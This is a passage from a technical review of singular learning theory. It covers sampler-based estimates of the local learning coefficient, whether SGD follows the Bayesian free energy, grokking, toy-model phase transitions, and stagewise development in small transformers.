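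RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD did best on networks with a million parameters or more. They were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and their estimates varied less, though their advantage was smaller at 100 million parameters. Plain SGLD could reach the right average at 10 million parameters, but only with step sizes at which many of its chains diverged. The authors prefer RMSProp-SGLD because its failures are easy to notice. When its steps are too large, its estimates are far above the maximum of d/2, whereas Adam-SGLD's estimates get worse gradually.

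On single attention heads of a four-layer language model, where the true learning coefficients are unknown, RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves over training across different step sizes, but SGLD did not. SGLD could also return plausible but inaccurate estimates without warning.

The benchmark leaves out degeneracies like that of the loss x⁴. In a deep linear network, λ always equals half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of solutions, whereas x⁴ has one such direction and a λ of 1/4. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) derives exact values of λ for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. With d inputs, K hidden units and p outputs, a typical solution has λ = K(d + p − 1)/2, provided K is not too large. These values would extend the benchmark to non-linear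 networks, but not to cases like x⁴, because λ is again half the number of such directions. The two-parameter algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues does handle those cases, and they suggest using it to calibrate samplers.

### Correcting for batch noise

The estimator depends on the loss at w*, which is a poor reference point when w* is not a minimum. Cai avoids it by using a formula that Imai proposed in 2019. The gamma distribution of the excess loss has variance λ/(nβ)² as well as mean λ/(nβ), so

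λ̂ = (nβ)² × variance of L_n(w) over the samples.

Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance, so the estimate needs no reference point. But measuring the loss on batches adds its own variance. In the earlier example, with λ = 200 and batches of 500, this noise would add about 37,700 to the estimate. Averaging 64 batches at each sampled point would still add about 590.

Cai therefore measures the loss on several fresh batches at each point. The spread between batches at the same point shows how large the noise is, and Cai subtracts this noise from the variance between points. On average, the result equals the variance that exact losses would have given along the same path, whether or not the chain has converged. The evaluation batches must be independent of those used to move the chain.

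In five small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the estimated noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance after 40 passes through the data. The uncorrected estimate fell between passes 40 and 100 in every network, while the corrected one fell early in training and then rose again. When the five networks were each tested with four strengths of the pull towards w*, this pattern appeared in 19 of the 20 cases.

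The correction does not remove sampling errors, including those from the step size and noisy gradients. A slope still affects the estimate, but it now adds (nβ)²|g|²/γ instead of subtracting it. The late rise in the MNIST networks could therefore reflect a steeper slope, a higher λ or both.

### Values, rankings and changes

The numerical value of λ̂ can be trusted only in models like those in the benchmark. Lau and colleagues also trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on MNIST and obtained a λ̂ of about 1,000. The true coefficient could be much higher, because the chains had only 400 steps and, with γ = 100 and 60,000 examples, any direction with curvature below 0.018 added less than half of its true contribution.

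Rankings by λ̂ are safer if the networks share the same architecture, data and settings. In the benchmark, the adaptive samplers ranked the solutions correctly even at step sizes too small to give accurate values. Lau and colleagues recommend comparing relative values while holding all but one factor constant. But a difference in λ̂ between two networks can still come from curvature, so it's worth repeating the comparison with other values of γ and ε.

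Most studies of training follow λ̂ in a single network over time. A constant bias doesn't affect these comparisons, but the slope and curvature at w* also change during training, and a sampler that worked at one checkpoint may fail at the next. A sudden change in λ̂ is good evidence that the loss landscape around the weights has changed. To attribute it to λ, researchers also have to show that the samples stayed near w*. This is doubtful for some large models. In the Pythia model with a billion parameters, standard chains moved the weights by several times their typical size.

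## Whether training by gradient descent follows the free energy

The free energy formula compares regions of parameter space by their shares of the posterior, however far apart they are, whereas SGD starts from one point and moves in small steps. In the earlier example of a simple and an accurate region, the simple one holds nearly all the posterior probability at 10,000 examples, but a network whose random starting weights lie near the accurate solution may still settle there. A Bayesian phase transition also happens as the number of examples grows, and that number is fixed in an ordinary training run. Applying the formula to a trained network therefore assumes that SGD ends up in each region about as often as a sample from the posterior would, and researchers disagree about how far this is true.

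### Arguments that SGD samples from the posterior

One argument treats the noise in SGD as heat. The gradient on a batch equals the gradient on the whole data set plus a random error. Suppose this error is normal, with the same variance in every direction and at every point, and let s² be its variance for a single example. With a small learning rate η and batches of B examples, the weights then approximately follow the Langevin equation, which physicists use for a particle jostled by molecules. In the long run, the probability of finding the weights at w is proportional to

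exp(−L_n(w)/T), with T = ηs²/(2B).

This is the posterior for a flat prior, with n replaced by 1/T. If η = 0.1, B = 100 and s = 1, then 1/T is 2,000, so SGD weighs the loss as if it had 2,000 examples, whatever the size of the dataset. Smith and Le (2017) point out in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the probability of a posterior sample landing in a given minimum is proportional to the evidence for that minimum. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch lowers 1/T, which gives λ more weight relative to the loss. Lau and colleagues' ResNet18 results are consistent with this, since both changes were associated with a lower estimated LLC.

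Other researchers compared SGD with Bayesian inference directly. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports that two variants of SGD found individual Boolean functions about as often as Bayesian inference would, with the Bayesian probabilities approximated by a Gaussian process. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues extended the comparison to standard networks and data sets. They trained each network many times to zero training error and treated two trained networks as the same function if they classified a test set identically. How often SGD found a function correlated closely with the function's posterior probability, even though these probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Skalse co-wrote this paper, which helps explain why his criticism of singular learning theory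 accepts this step.

Such counts cover only functions that turn up in a feasible number of runs, and the scale is so long that an error by a factor of a thousand hardly shows. That accuracy would be enough for large gaps in λ, since a factor of a thousand corresponds to a gap of only 0.75 at n = 10,000. But the comparison is between functions, not regions of parameter space, and it does not test whether λ determines the probabilities.

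### Where the approximation fails

The noise in SGD varies with direction. When a model matches the true distribution, the covariance of single-example gradients equals the Fisher information matrix, which in turn equals the Hessian. With batch size B and learning rate η, the gradient noise in a direction of curvature h then has variance h/B, and the weights spread out along that direction with variance η/(2B), regardless of h. If the noise were uniform, with temperature T, the variance of the weights would be T/h.

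| Curvature h | Variance with uniform noise | Variance with noise proportional to h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 0 | grows without limit | no movement |

The values are for the same η, B and s as above. The Langevin argument relies on the weights moving through the whole volume of good parameters, but this kind of noise vanishes in the directions that make the volume large.

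Weights also move during training at a different speed than the Langevin equation with constant noise predicts. According to the equation, they should drift through a flat region by a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) cites measurements in which networks moved faster than this early in training and more slowly later, and its own experiments agree. An earlier theory by Mandt and colleagues derived a Bayesian posterior from SGD, but it assumed that the loss is quadratic around its minimum, which is generally false for neural networks.

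### Two models of long training runs

Hennick and De Baerdemacker replace ordinary diffusion with diffusion through a porous material, where dead ends and narrow passages slow a particle down. They use the LLC, λ, as the dimension of the material. The spectral dimension d_s describes how fast the volume that SGD has reached grows with time. The distance travelled after t steps should grow as t to the power d_s/(2λ). If the process settles down within a region of constant λ, the weights there follow a distribution proportional to exp(−L_n(w)/D), in suitable units. This is again a tempered posterior, but its temperature D depends on λ and on the length scale ξ at which one averages over the movement.

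The power law fits well. For the small language model TinyStories-1M, the fitted exponent is 0.33, so doubling the number of steps increases the distance by 26 per cent. For ResNet18 the exponent is 0.004, and the weights hardly move. The fit is weak evidence for the role of λ, however, because d_s is calculated from the same distances. Any other value of λ would fit equally well with a different d_s. The prediction that d_s is at most λ was also tested, but given how d_s is calculated, this prediction only means that the exponent is at most 1/2, the value for ordinary diffusion.

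The comparison with the posterior used many small networks trained on a two-class toy problem. SGD favoured one cluster of solutions more than SGLD samples of the posterior did. After the correction for temperature, the two distributions almost agreed, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. This agreement is partly a result of fitting, because ξ was chosen to make the theoretical SGD distribution match the observed one. The theory also assumes a steady state and does not yet cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which engineers use for most large models.

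Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, keeps the uniform noise of the Langevin equation but allows any analytic loss, and asks where the weights go after the training loss reaches zero. Take the loss x²y⁴, whose solutions have an LLC of 1/2 on the y-axis and 1/4 on the x-axis and at the origin. At (0, y), the noise can move the weights sideways by a distance proportional to 1/y² before the loss pushes them back. This distance grows near the origin, which produces an average drift of −2/y along the axis. The drift grows without limit as y approaches zero, and the weights reach the origin. They then move along the x-axis, where the drift of −1/(2x) is too weak to hold them at the origin, so they end up among the solutions with the lower LLC.

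In general, Larsson sorts the zero-loss solutions by λ and multiplicity and derives a candidate for the limiting motion on each set. The motion passes to increasingly degenerate sets and ends in the most degenerate one it can reach by a continuous path through zero-loss solutions. The analysis does not cover movement between solutions that no such path connects. Larsson does not prove that the Langevin process converges to this motion, or that the pieces from different sets can be joined. The method needs uniform noise and an analytic loss, so it excludes ReLU networks and noise proportional to the Hessian. The motion can also be slow, because one unit of time in the limit takes about 1/η² steps, or a million at η = 0.001.

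Li and colleagues proved in 2022 that when solutions form a smooth surface and the loss rises quadratically in every direction leading off it, SGD drifts along the surface towards flatter minima. λ is the same everywhere on such a surface, so this drift depends on curvature and not on λ.

### A toy model with both kinds of transition

Chen and colleagues studied a network small enough to sample its posterior and to train many times. It is the toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. The network compresses six numbers into two and then tries to restore them:

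f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a two-by-six matrix and b holds six biases, which makes 18 parameters. In each example, one input chosen at random takes a value between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero. Each column of W represents one input as an arrow in the plane.

Chen and colleagues proved that several arrangements of these arrows in regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the true loss is zero. In the 5-gon, five arrows of length 1.17 point to the corners of a pentagon, and the network ignores the sixth input. In the 6-gon, all six arrows have length 1.32. Neighbouring arrows point partly in the same direction, so an input of 1 also adds 0.87 to each neighbouring output. A bias of −0.62 reduces this error to 0.25 and leaves the correct output at 1.13. The 5⁺-gon is a 5-gon that always outputs 1/12 for the input it ignores, which is that input's average value.

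For these solutions, λ is half the number of independent directions in parameter space that change the loss. Rotating the figure doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 of the 18 directions, so λ = 17/2 for the 6-gon. In the 5-gon, the unused arrow (two parameters) and its bias can also move freely, which leaves 14 directions, so λ = 14/2.

| Solution | Free directions | λ | Mean squared error |
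|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 4 | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5⁺-gon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6-gon | 1 | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

**The Bayesian transition.** The free energy formula uses the negative log-likelihood as the loss. The paper defines the likelihood as proportional to exp(−½|x − f(x)|²), so the loss is half the squared error. The loss gap between the 5-gon and 6-gon is then 0.0103, and they tie when n/log n = 1.5/0.0103 = 146, at about n = 1,010. Using the squared errors without halving them would give a gap of 0.02055 and a tie near n = 445.

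Chen and colleagues predicted a transition from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at n = 601. They used the full squared error and added a constant of 2.75 nats in favour of the 5-gon, because its parameters are closer to zero, where their normal prior is highest. To test the prediction, they sampled the posterior with a standard algorithm, using ten data sets for each n, and classified the samples mainly by counting the corners of the figure. The samples moved from 5-gons to 6-gons between n = 600 and n = 700.

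With the halved loss and the same constant, the prediction would be about 1,320. If the sampler used the likelihood as stated, the omitted constants would have to favour the 6-gon by about 6 nats to explain the observed transition. This is possible because they include the curvature of the three directions that only the 6-gon fixes. The experiment therefore confirms the order of the two solutions and the rough scale of n, but it tests the transition's exact location less strongly than the match between 601 and 600–700 suggests. The same caution applies to the ties at 327 and 380 that Chen and colleagues calculated for another pair of solutions.

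Chen and colleagues call a move from one critical point to another during training a dynamical transition. They trained the network on 1,000 examples, starting near a 4-gon so that it would pass through solutions with high loss. In fewer than a third of the 30 runs, the loss stayed on a plateau, dropped suddenly and stayed on another. The plateaus matched known critical points, and the estimated LLC jumped whenever the loss dropped. They also started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100 and again saw plateaus at the known solutions, with higher LLC estimates at lower losses. The estimates were negative for the most degenerate 4-gons, so Chen and colleagues rely only on the order of the estimates.

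The longest sequence of SGD transitions listed in "Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" goes from variants of the 4-gon to the 5-gon and then to the 5⁺-gon. The paper reports no SGD run that moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although at 1,000 examples the posterior had already made that move. The 5⁺-gon has the same λ as the 6-gon and a higher loss, so by the leading terms of the free energy it does not hold most of the posterior at any n, yet SGD still moved there. The paper suggests that a Bayesian transition may have no counterpart in training if the two regions are far apart or separated by a barrier of high loss.

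They therefore propose a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It states that for every dynamical transition there is some n at which the posterior probabilities of the same two regions change order, even if a third region is more probable than either. With the paper's losses, this happens near n = 1,590 for the 5-gon and 5⁺-gon. The hypothesis is easy to satisfy because, apart from the constants, it requires only that the loss falls and λ rises. All the observed transitions are consistent with it, but for two of them the probabilities are equal at such a small n that the authors consider their analysis inconclusive.

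### Grokking

Grokking is a late jump from memorising the training examples to generalising. Power and colleagues described it in small networks that learn arithmetic. A common task is modular addition, in which the network is given two numbers a and b and must output the remainder of a + b after division by a prime p. With p = 53 there are 2,809 pairs. A network trained on 40 per cent of them may soon answer all the training pairs correctly while failing on the rest. Much later, with training accuracy still at 100 per cent, its accuracy on new pairs rises sharply.

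If the generalising solution has the lower λ, the free energy could explain why training ends there. It does not explain the delay in reaching that solution, since the data set is the same throughout training.

In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether the time between memorising and generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy, a hypothesis modelled on Arrhenius's law for chemical reactions. He trained 500 networks on modular addition with p = 53, of which 168 grokked, and plotted the logarithm of the time against the change in free energy. The fitted line sloped downwards, with a low R². Lakkapragada considers this consistent with the hypothesis, but the formula as printed gives an upward slope for any positive temperature. The analysis also leaves out the 332 networks that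 had not grokked, some of which may have needed more training.

Lakkapragada repeated the test with 60 toy models of superposition, and this time the line sloped upwards. With a cruder method of detecting transitions it sloped downwards, and he calls the result inconclusive. The hypothesis is doubtful because in Arrhenius's law the rate of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier between the two states, not on the difference in their energies. Lakkapragada lists estimating such barriers as future work.

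His control experiments also show errors in the estimated LLCs. For linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and 100 outputs, the fitted curve gives about 4,440, while the exact value is 5,000. For polynomials fitted to inputs in a short interval, the estimates were below the theoretical value. He attributes this to different polynomials agreeing on the interval, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. More likely, high powers of small numbers hardly affect the loss, and the sampler undercounts such shallow directions. For example, x¹⁰ has a mean square of only about 5 × 10⁻⁸ on inputs between −0.5 and 0.5.

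Cullen and colleagues tested whether grokking coincides with a fall in λ. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units that square their inputs, again with p = 53, and repeated the run with 100 random seeds. The LLC, estimated from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell while accuracy on new pairs increased and training accuracy barely changed. This is the clearest evidence in either study that SGD moves towards more degenerate solutions when the loss has stopped falling.

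The fall in the LLC estimate could also come from a fall in curvature. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues peaked and fell with the LLC during the transition, and the two diverged only afterwards. At the sampler settings used, a direction with curvature below about 0.17 adds less than half of what it should to the estimate. Cullen and colleagues found that estimates for a single trained network varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's step size and the strength of its pull towards the trained weights.

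Their exact formulas do not support the claimed order of the two solutions. For memorising, they assume that training changes only the output weights and obtain a λ between ½p(2p−1) and ½pK, where K is the number of hidden units. For generalising, their formula for a typical solution gives a λ of ½K(3p−1). With p = 53 and K = 1,024, memorising has a λ of at most 27,136, and generalising has a λ of 80,896. The two numbers are hard to compare because the memorising value does not account for any freedom or constraint in the hidden weights.

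The second number is also too high for this task. With 2,809 possible inputs and 53 outputs, the Hessian at an exact solution has a rank of at most 148,877. The network has 162,816 parameters, so the upper bound (d + ρ)/4 limits λ to about 77,900, even if the network trains on every pair. The paper does warn that the formula is a reference value and that trained networks may have a lower LLC.

They were more successful in predicting how λ depends on size. The formula predicts that λ grows in proportion to K and linearly with p, and the estimates at the end of training followed both patterns. But the growth with K counts against the idea that SGD finds the solution with the lowest free energy. Networks of every width they tried learned to generalise, so a wide network could use a narrow network's solution and leave its other units idle. According to their analysis, such a solution would have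 a lower λ, but the trained networks did not reach it.

Grokking also creates a problem for the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Cullen and colleagues' measurements suggest that the generalising solution has both a lower true loss and a lower λ than the memorising one. If so, the generalising solution has the higher posterior probability at every sample size, and the transition during training has no Bayesian counterpart, unless the constant terms in the free energy reverse the order at some sample sizes.

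### What carries over to SGD

Theorems link the free energy only to idealised training. If the noise is uniform and training lasts long enough for the starting point not to matter, the weights follow a tempered posterior. The probability that they lie in a given region then depends on that region's free energy at an effective sample size, which the learning rate and batch size determine. No comparable theorem covers ordinary SGD noise or Adam over a realistic number of steps. The gradient is zero at the same points for SGD and posterior sampling, so the two often have the same candidate solutions even when they end up at different ones.

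The best-supported finding is that SGD more often finds functions with a high posterior probability, a regularity that has been measured. There is less evidence for the link between λ and the stages of training. In the toy model, the estimated LLC rises as the loss falls, while in grokking it falls once the training loss is nearly flat. Both patterns fit a trade-off between loss and degeneracy, but so would almost any sequence in which at least one of them improves. Similar studies of small transformers and reinforcement learning each have to establish the pattern for their own systems.

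Treating the number of training steps as the number of examples is only an analogy. It gave the wrong final solution in the toy model, and it can't be used to calculate when a transition will happen, which depends on paths and barriers that λ does not measure.

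## Stages of learning in small transformers

Developmental interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal structure forms during training. Researchers estimate the LLC at many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way. They claim that structure forms in stages, and that changes in degeneracy can reveal a stage before anyone knows what the network is learning. *Developmental Interpretability*, which outlines the agenda, describes the aim as building tools to find and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities.

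*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes how researchers model SGD as idealised Bayesian learning, use singular learning theory to predict stages of learning, and test the predictions on networks trained in the usual way.

### Two small networks and their LLC curves

For *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two transformers. The first is a language model with 3.4 million parameters and two attention-only layers of eight heads each. They trained it for 50,000 steps on about five billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

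The second transformer has 51,717 parameters and trained for 500,000 steps on a synthetic task. Each sequence has its own hidden vector t of four random numbers. The network receives pairs (x, y), where y is t·x plus noise, and has to predict y for the next x. Because t differs between sequences, the network has to infer it from the earlier pairs. This is in-context learning, the use of examples in the input without any change to the weights.

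Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each LLC curve and computed its slope against the logarithm of the number of steps. They drew a stage boundary wherever the curve was flat, or nearly flat and flatter than at neighbouring checkpoints. The idea comes from Bayesian phase transitions, in which λ stays constant while the posterior is concentrated in one region and changes when the posterior moves to another. They expected the LLC to change more gradually in SGD, with a brief pause near each solution. The rule gave five stages for each network.

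### Word pairs, phrases and induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. If the tokens A B occurred earlier and A has just occurred again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token. This works for any pair, including pairs that never occurred in training. The induction head relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records the preceding token at each position. It finds B by attending to a position where the recorded token is A.

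| Stage | Steps | Changes in the language model |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Starts to use token positions and learns common phrases of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attend more and more to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads become induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

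Hoogland and colleagues measured each change differently. For LM1, they compared the model's predictions with the observed frequencies of word pairs. The match was best at about step 900, when the cross-entropy was 0.3 nats above its lowest possible value. For LM2, they set the position information to zero, which barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards.

They found the induction heads by planting a repeated token in random sequences and measuring where each head attended. (Their appendix describes attention to the token's first occurrence, not to the token after it. This is probably a slip, since a head that attended there would only detect repeats.) The in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, improved at the same time. For example, in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the model became better at completing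 "Dursley" once the name had appeared.

The stages overlap more than the table shows. The heads that later form the induction circuit begin to work together in LM2, and attention to the previous token rises through LM3 and LM4. The LLC falls during LM3. Hoogland and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest that the fall may involve interaction between heads.

They also trained a one-layer language model, which cannot form this two-layer circuit. It too had learned the word-pair statistics by step 900, but this was its second stage boundary rather than its first, so the same milestone can come at different places in the sequence of stages. The one-layer model's LLC had fallen between steps 400 and 900, for reasons they did not investigate.

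### When the LLC falls and the loss barely moves

In the first 1,000 steps (LR1), the regression model learned to predict roughly zero for every input, which is the best answer for a network that ignores the earlier pairs. In LR2, which lasted until step 40,000, it learned to use those pairs, and its LLC rose. The LLC fell markedly in LR3 and LR4, which ended at steps 126,000 and 320,000. Predictions on typical sequences changed little during these two stages, but the model became worse at sequences with unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in LR5.

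They suggest that part of the fall comes from layer normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size and multiplies each one by a learned weight. During LR3 and LR4, many of these weights in the last such step shrank to nearly zero, as did many of the output weights after it. The network's prediction then depended on only a few activations, which may have left many other parameters with no effect on the output.

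Shrinking these weights does not necessarily lower λ by itself. The output depends on the product of a normalisation weight and the output weight after it. As in the earlier examples (ab − 1)²/2 and x²y², this product contributes 1/2 to λ whether its correct value is one or zero. Any fall in λ would have to come from elsewhere, such as the weights that write to activations the output no longer uses. But if both factors shrink, the curvature shrinks too, which lowers the estimate λ̂ even when λ stays the same. Hoogland and colleagues treat their argument as a conjecture and note that it holds only if the weights reach exactly zero.

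As with grokking, the free energy could explain why the network ends at the more degenerate solution, but not why it gets there late. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining these stages is an open problem.

### A solution that appears and then fades

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a version of the regression task with two known solutions. They drew the hidden vector from a fixed list of M vectors. A network can memorise the list and average its vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs seen so far. This gives the lowest possible loss. It can also use ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large values. Ridge regression ignores the list and also works for new vectors. The advantage of memorising the list shrinks as the list gets longer.

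The experiment used 24 networks with 2.65 million parameters each. The number of vectors in the training list, M, ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one network got a new vector every time. Networks with M up to 128 ended close to the memorising solution, and those with M of 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. When M was between 16 and 128, the loss on new vectors first fell towards the level of ridge regression and then rose again, as the general solution appeared and then faded. The loss began to rise later for longer lists, at 2,570 steps for M = 16 and 14,700 for M = 128.

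Carroll and colleagues explain this with the trade-off in the free energy, where two solutions tie when n/log n = Δλ/ΔL.

1. For small M, memorising has both a lower loss and a lower λ, so the network goes straight to it.
2. For intermediate M, memorising has a lower loss but a higher λ. The network approaches ridge regression first and memorises later.
3. For large M, the loss gap is tiny and the gap in λ is large, so the tie lies beyond the end of training.

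To check this, Carroll and colleagues estimated the LLC of the trained networks. Among the networks that memorised, the LLC rose with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the M where the fading began, as the explanation requires. However, the estimates stopped rising above M = 32, which they did not expect. Some of the sampling chains for small M had also not settled, so those estimates may be too low. Such an error would favour the explanation, which requires memorising to have the lower λ when M is small.

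The LLC during training gives mixed support. For some of the smaller intermediate values of M, it spiked near the turning point, as expected if the network was moving to a more complex solution. For larger values there was no clear spike, though a general fall in the LLC at about the same time may have hidden one.

Each step used new sequences, so the number of examples seen grew with the number of steps, unlike in grokking, but the formula still does not give the timing. For M = 128, the network had seen about 15 million sequences at the turning point. For the two solutions to have equal free energy at that n, the gap in λ must be about 910,000 times the gap in loss, so even a loss gap of 0.001 would need a gap in λ of 910. At the sampler's setting of nβ = 30, an estimated gap of that size would mean that disturbing the weights raises the loss by 30 more at one solution than at the other,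 whereas a network that always predicts zero has a loss of only about 8.

The theory also predicts that every network trained on a finite list will eventually memorise it, yet those with M of 362 or more stayed with ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider whether these networks were too small, trained too briefly or lost the ability to change, but reach no conclusion. Too little training is not an obvious explanation, since the turning point for M = 256 came at step 29,700 of 150,000.

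Nguyen and Reddy studied a similar effect in a classification task and proposed instead that the network learns to use its context faster than it memorises. If that also holds here, the network could learn the general solution first without any preference for low λ.

### Testing the stage boundaries

A computer can apply Hoogland and colleagues' boundary rule without human judgement once its settings are fixed, but the result depends on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether the rule uses training steps or their logarithm. The team does not report choosing these settings before looking at the structures. They chose the language model's architecture because earlier researchers had found induction heads in it, then searched for measurements that changed in each stage. With enough measurements, some will change near almost any boundary, and the paper includes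 no test of how well arbitrary boundaries would have done.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* uses a looser rule for stage boundaries, placing some where a curve changes steepness and others at reversals or extreme points. The paper mentions using only minima and maxima as an alternative. It finds an early stage of rapid learning, a stage in which two attention heads handle overlapping sets of numbers, and one in which they specialise.

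**The loss and the Hessian.** In the regression model, the loss curve clearly shows the boundaries at 1,000 and 40,000 steps. Hoogland and colleagues also tracked two measures of curvature, the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and report that these reveal only one of the four boundaries. They describe the curvature as starting to rise again at about 120,000 steps, close to the boundary at 126,000. Together, the loss and the curvature therefore indicate three of the four boundaries, at least approximately.

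The curvature also changed direction at about 20,000 steps, in the middle of LR2, where the LLC marks no stage boundary. The model's behaviour changed at nearly the same time. From about 23,000 steps, it gained no further benefit from the later pairs in a sequence, while its use of the early pairs kept improving. One such coincidence proves little, but the paper gives the same kind of evidence for the LLC.

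The Hessian comparison supports the LLC curve in one respect. After about 120,000 steps, λ̂ kept falling while the curvature rose, so a general loss of curvature cannot explain the fall in λ̂ during LR4. But the trace and the largest eigenvalue mainly reflect the steepest directions, so shallower directions may still have flattened.

Five language models with different starting weights and batches all showed LM1 to LM4, although the last stage split further in three of them. Five regression models showed the same five stages with little variation. The shape of the curves is therefore reproducible, but the interpretations of the stages are based on the main runs.

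Changing the sampler's batch size made little difference to the estimates for the regression model. The paper does not show whether the boundaries move when γ or β changes. This matters most for the language model, where nβ was about 22 and γ was 100, so directions with a curvature below about 4.6 contributed less than half of their proper share to λ̂. Directions much shallower than that contribute in proportion to their curvature. The LLC curve could therefore be close to a curve of the Hessian's trace, but the paper does not compare the two for this model.

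Stages of learning can also be found without estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC). *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) found that shallow transformers trained on algorithmic tasks formed partial solutions while their performance stayed flat. During these plateaus, the networks' outputs became repetitive and their internal activations for different tokens became nearly parallel. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a transition in a network that learns to predict line breaks, marked by a short-lived direction of negative curvature. The weights are not at a minimum at such a point, so the LLC is not defined there.

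Hoogland and colleagues' title says that degeneracy "drives" development, but their experiments only show that the two change at similar times. They leave a test of causation to future work. Researchers can compute the LLC without first knowing the task or the mechanism, which is not true of most of these measures. They can use it to decide when in training to look for changes, but they still need other methods to find out what changed.

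### Larger models

Nobody has yet matched a sequence of LLC stages to known structures in a large language model. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) list earlier LLC work on the Pythia models and on a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores the outputs of other models. They note that none of this work had an independently identified mechanism for comparison. They studied how Pythia-1B learns to close brackets, a skill that developed gradually and stayed incomplete.

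Methods that do not use the LLC also provide evidence of broad phases in language model training. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* tracks features (patterns of activation that represent something in the text) across checkpoints. Most features began to form around one point in training, after an earlier phase of statistical learning, and more complex ones formed later. This resembles the order in the small language model, where word-pair statistics came before induction heads.

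Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to produce separate plateaus in the LLC. If a large model learns thousands of smaller skills at overlapping times, its total LLC could rise smoothly even if it learns each skill abruptly.

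## Tracing model components and training data

The total LLC of a large model may hide the separate skills the model learns, so researchers have begun to measure individual parts of a network and how each part responds to particular kinds of text. They hope to learn what each part does and which data shaped it.

### Refined learning coefficients

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) adapts the LLC in two ways. The weight-refined LLC varies only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and holds the rest at their trained values. The data-refined LLC computes the loss on a different data distribution, such as computer code. To estimate either version, Wang and colleagues run the usual SGLD chain, but update only the chosen weights and compute the loss and its gradients on the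 chosen data.

The coefficients of a model's components do not always add up to the coefficient of the whole model. Suppose the weights u and v belong to different components and the solution is at u = v = 0.

| Excess loss | λ, only u varies | λ, only v varies | λ, both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (u+v)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| u²v² | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

With the loss (u+v)², both components share one constraint, and adding their coefficients counts it twice. The loss u²v² arises when two components can each replace the other. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output a + b − ab with a = b = 1. Setting either to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero changes it to 0. Each component has a coefficient of zero on its own, although the output depends on at least one of them being present.

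Wang and colleagues tracked the LLC of each of the 16 heads in the two-layer language model where Hoogland and colleagues had found induction heads. They first classified the heads by behaviour as previous-token heads, a current-token head, induction heads and "multigram" heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, here usually three or four, which may have gaps. A standard clustering algorithm given only the heads' LLC curves over training sorted them into the same groups. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC tended to have memorised more multigrams, while heads with a lower LLC did something that a short rule can describe, such as induction or matching brackets. This fits the interpretation of λ as a description length. But the sample is small, with only eight heads in each layer, and Wang and colleagues could not have grouped the heads confidently from their LLCs at the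 end of training.

They then predicted that the induction heads would have a higher LLC on code, which contains many repeated names and phrases, than on the training data, and that heads specialising in multigrams uncommon in code would have a lower one. Both predictions held. The two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary training text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. When the authors removed each head in turn, the examples where predictions worsened most contained more punctuation and special characters for this head than for the other.

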